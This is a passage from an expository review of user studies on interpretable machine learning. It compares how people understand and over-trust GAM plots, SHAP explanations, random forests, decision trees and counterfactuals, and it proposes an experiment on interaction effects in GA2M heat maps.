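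Taken together, the interpretable models were not significantly better or worse than the forests on either task, but participants found them more confusing. In the school survey, participants were best at anticipating the predictions of the forest without SHAP, the model they had the least information about. In the housing survey, they did best with the forest that had SHAP plots. They were worst at naming the most important feature when they used the decision tree, because they tended to choose the feature at the top or bottom of the diagram.

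There are good reasons not to conclude that people understood the forests. Participants anticipated a prediction by choosing between two answers, which a teacher can often do by judging the student, without knowing how the model works. Everyone also saw a ranking of features by overall importance, so even the plain forest came with an explanation. Each participant did each task only once per model, which makes small differences hard to detect. The question about the most important feature was also ambiguous, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge. Some people named the feature that mattered most for the particular student or house instead of the one that mattered most overall.

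The study provides stronger evidence that extra information can hinder people. In the school survey, participants who said they were confused did much worse at anticipating predictions, except with the plain forest. A linear formula did not help much with this task either, which agrees with the earlier evidence that people struggle to work out how a coefficient affects a particular case.

If users understand two models equally well, the more accurate one should lead to better decisions. In the housing example, tax inspectors could visit only a quarter of the houses. Of the houses that the best black-box model ranked in the top quarter, 85% were above the price threshold, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model. In the student example, the school could tutor only a quarter of the students, and the corresponding figure was 77% for both kinds of model.

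A third comparison covers explanations of black boxes rather than models that people use directly. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) compared additive explanations, which show one curve per feature, with explanations that include interactions, such as decision trees. The trees tended to reproduce the black box more accurately. But in a user study, machine learning practitioners made better use of the additive explanations on various tasks. They distrusted linear explanations as too simple and found large trees overwhelming, but had neither problem with the additive curves.

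This result supports the additive form but not the interactions. The best additive approximation of the running function ranks the four viruses correctly but leaves out the interaction. An explanation that includes the interaction would be exact, but people might not use it as well.

The three studies' findings on explicit models as a class differ, but in each study people did well with a simple display. The GAM plots took less mental effort than SHAP plots, the forest without SHAP had the least to read, and curves were easier to use than large trees. The heat maps in a GA2M make its display less simple, so its users may not get the benefits found with the plain GAM.

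### Confidence that exceeds understanding

People can trust a model more because it comes with plots, even if they don't understand them. Kaur and colleagues asked survey participants what the plots' axes represented. For the single-feature plots, only 1.9% described the score axis accurately, and another 7.5% were partly right. Nearly half did not understand it at all, and many of them mistook the score for the model's prediction. These figures combine the GAM and SHAP groups, so the GAM users' higher scores on factual questions don't show that they understood what the plots measured.

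Despite this, about two thirds of participants leaned toward deploying the model. Many relied on intuition or on the mere existence of the plots. In the earlier study, one participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

Experience helped somewhat. Data scientists with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. They were also less likely to find the explanations reasonable, though that correlation was only −0.17, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in those ratings. But one participant with four years of experience saw no problems with a scrambled explanation, while another with two months worried about the jump in income around age 38.

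Stated confidence in a model is also a poor predictor of how closely people follow it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were a quarter of a point more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-feature model. But their own price estimates were no closer to the model's. The difference in confidence was not significant when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with lower apartment prices.

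Another danger is that people conclude too much from an explanation they understand. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw four kinds of explanation of a model that predicted the risk of a disease:

- The model itself, either a logistic regression with its coefficients or a decision tree.
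- A map of how the prediction changes with two features while the others stay fixed.
- A counterfactual, the smallest change that would alter the prediction.
- A bar chart of each feature's overall importance.

For each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the correct answer for the other was "cannot infer". For example, a bar chart of feature importance doesn't show whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the risk. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The figures marked "about" in the table come from the coefficients of the study's statistical model.

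| Explanation | Correct about what it shows | Correct about what it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

People understood the map best, but only about a quarter recognized what it left out. A typical mistake was to conclude that the two features on the map were the most influential. For three of the four explanations, people did worse than guessing on the second kind of statement, so many must have drawn conclusions that the explanation did not support. With the importance chart and the model itself, people who drew such conclusions were significantly more confident than those who did not.

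Both models were simple and the explanations were exact, so the errors came from the readers, and Rudin's objection that post-hoc explanations can be wrong does not apply. People shown the model itself gave the fewest correct answers about what the explanation did show, and they still read too much into it.

The map that scored high showed the prediction itself, high risk or low risk, for one person. A GA2M's heat map shows only what one interaction adds, and the reader has to combine it with two curves. The high score therefore does not necessarily conflict with the earlier evidence that people have trouble with heat maps. A map of the prediction may be better for someone deciding about a single patient, and a program can draw one from any kind of model.

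### Interactions and kernel models

None of these studies included a kernel model. They therefore provide no evidence on whether people make better decisions with an explicit model than with a kernel model, or with the lists of similar past cases that a kernel model can supply. The explicit models that the participants used had no listed interactions either. They were linear regressions, logistic regressions and a GAM of single-feature curves. (Decision trees can contain interactions, but they don't list them as terms.)

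The missing test could follow the design of the apartment experiments, which held the predictions constant and changed only the presentation. Researchers could show one group the curves and heat maps of a GA2M, another group the Shapley values of a tree ensemble, and a third group the most similar past cases from a kernel model. All three models would compute the same function.

The function should contain an error that only an interaction reveals, so that the study can test whether visible interactions matter. Suppose asthma lowers the log-odds of death by 0.8 in older patients and raises them by 0.8 in younger ones. If the two age groups are equally large and asthma is equally common in both, the effects cancel and the single-feature graph for asthma is flat. The heat map of asthma and age would show the error. A plot of asthma's Shapley values would show some asthmatic patients above zero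 and others below, but not that age makes the difference, unless the user colored the points by age. The similar cases might not reveal the pattern. In principle the GA2M has a clear advantage, but its users would still have to read the heat map correctly and recognize that the pattern makes no medical sense.
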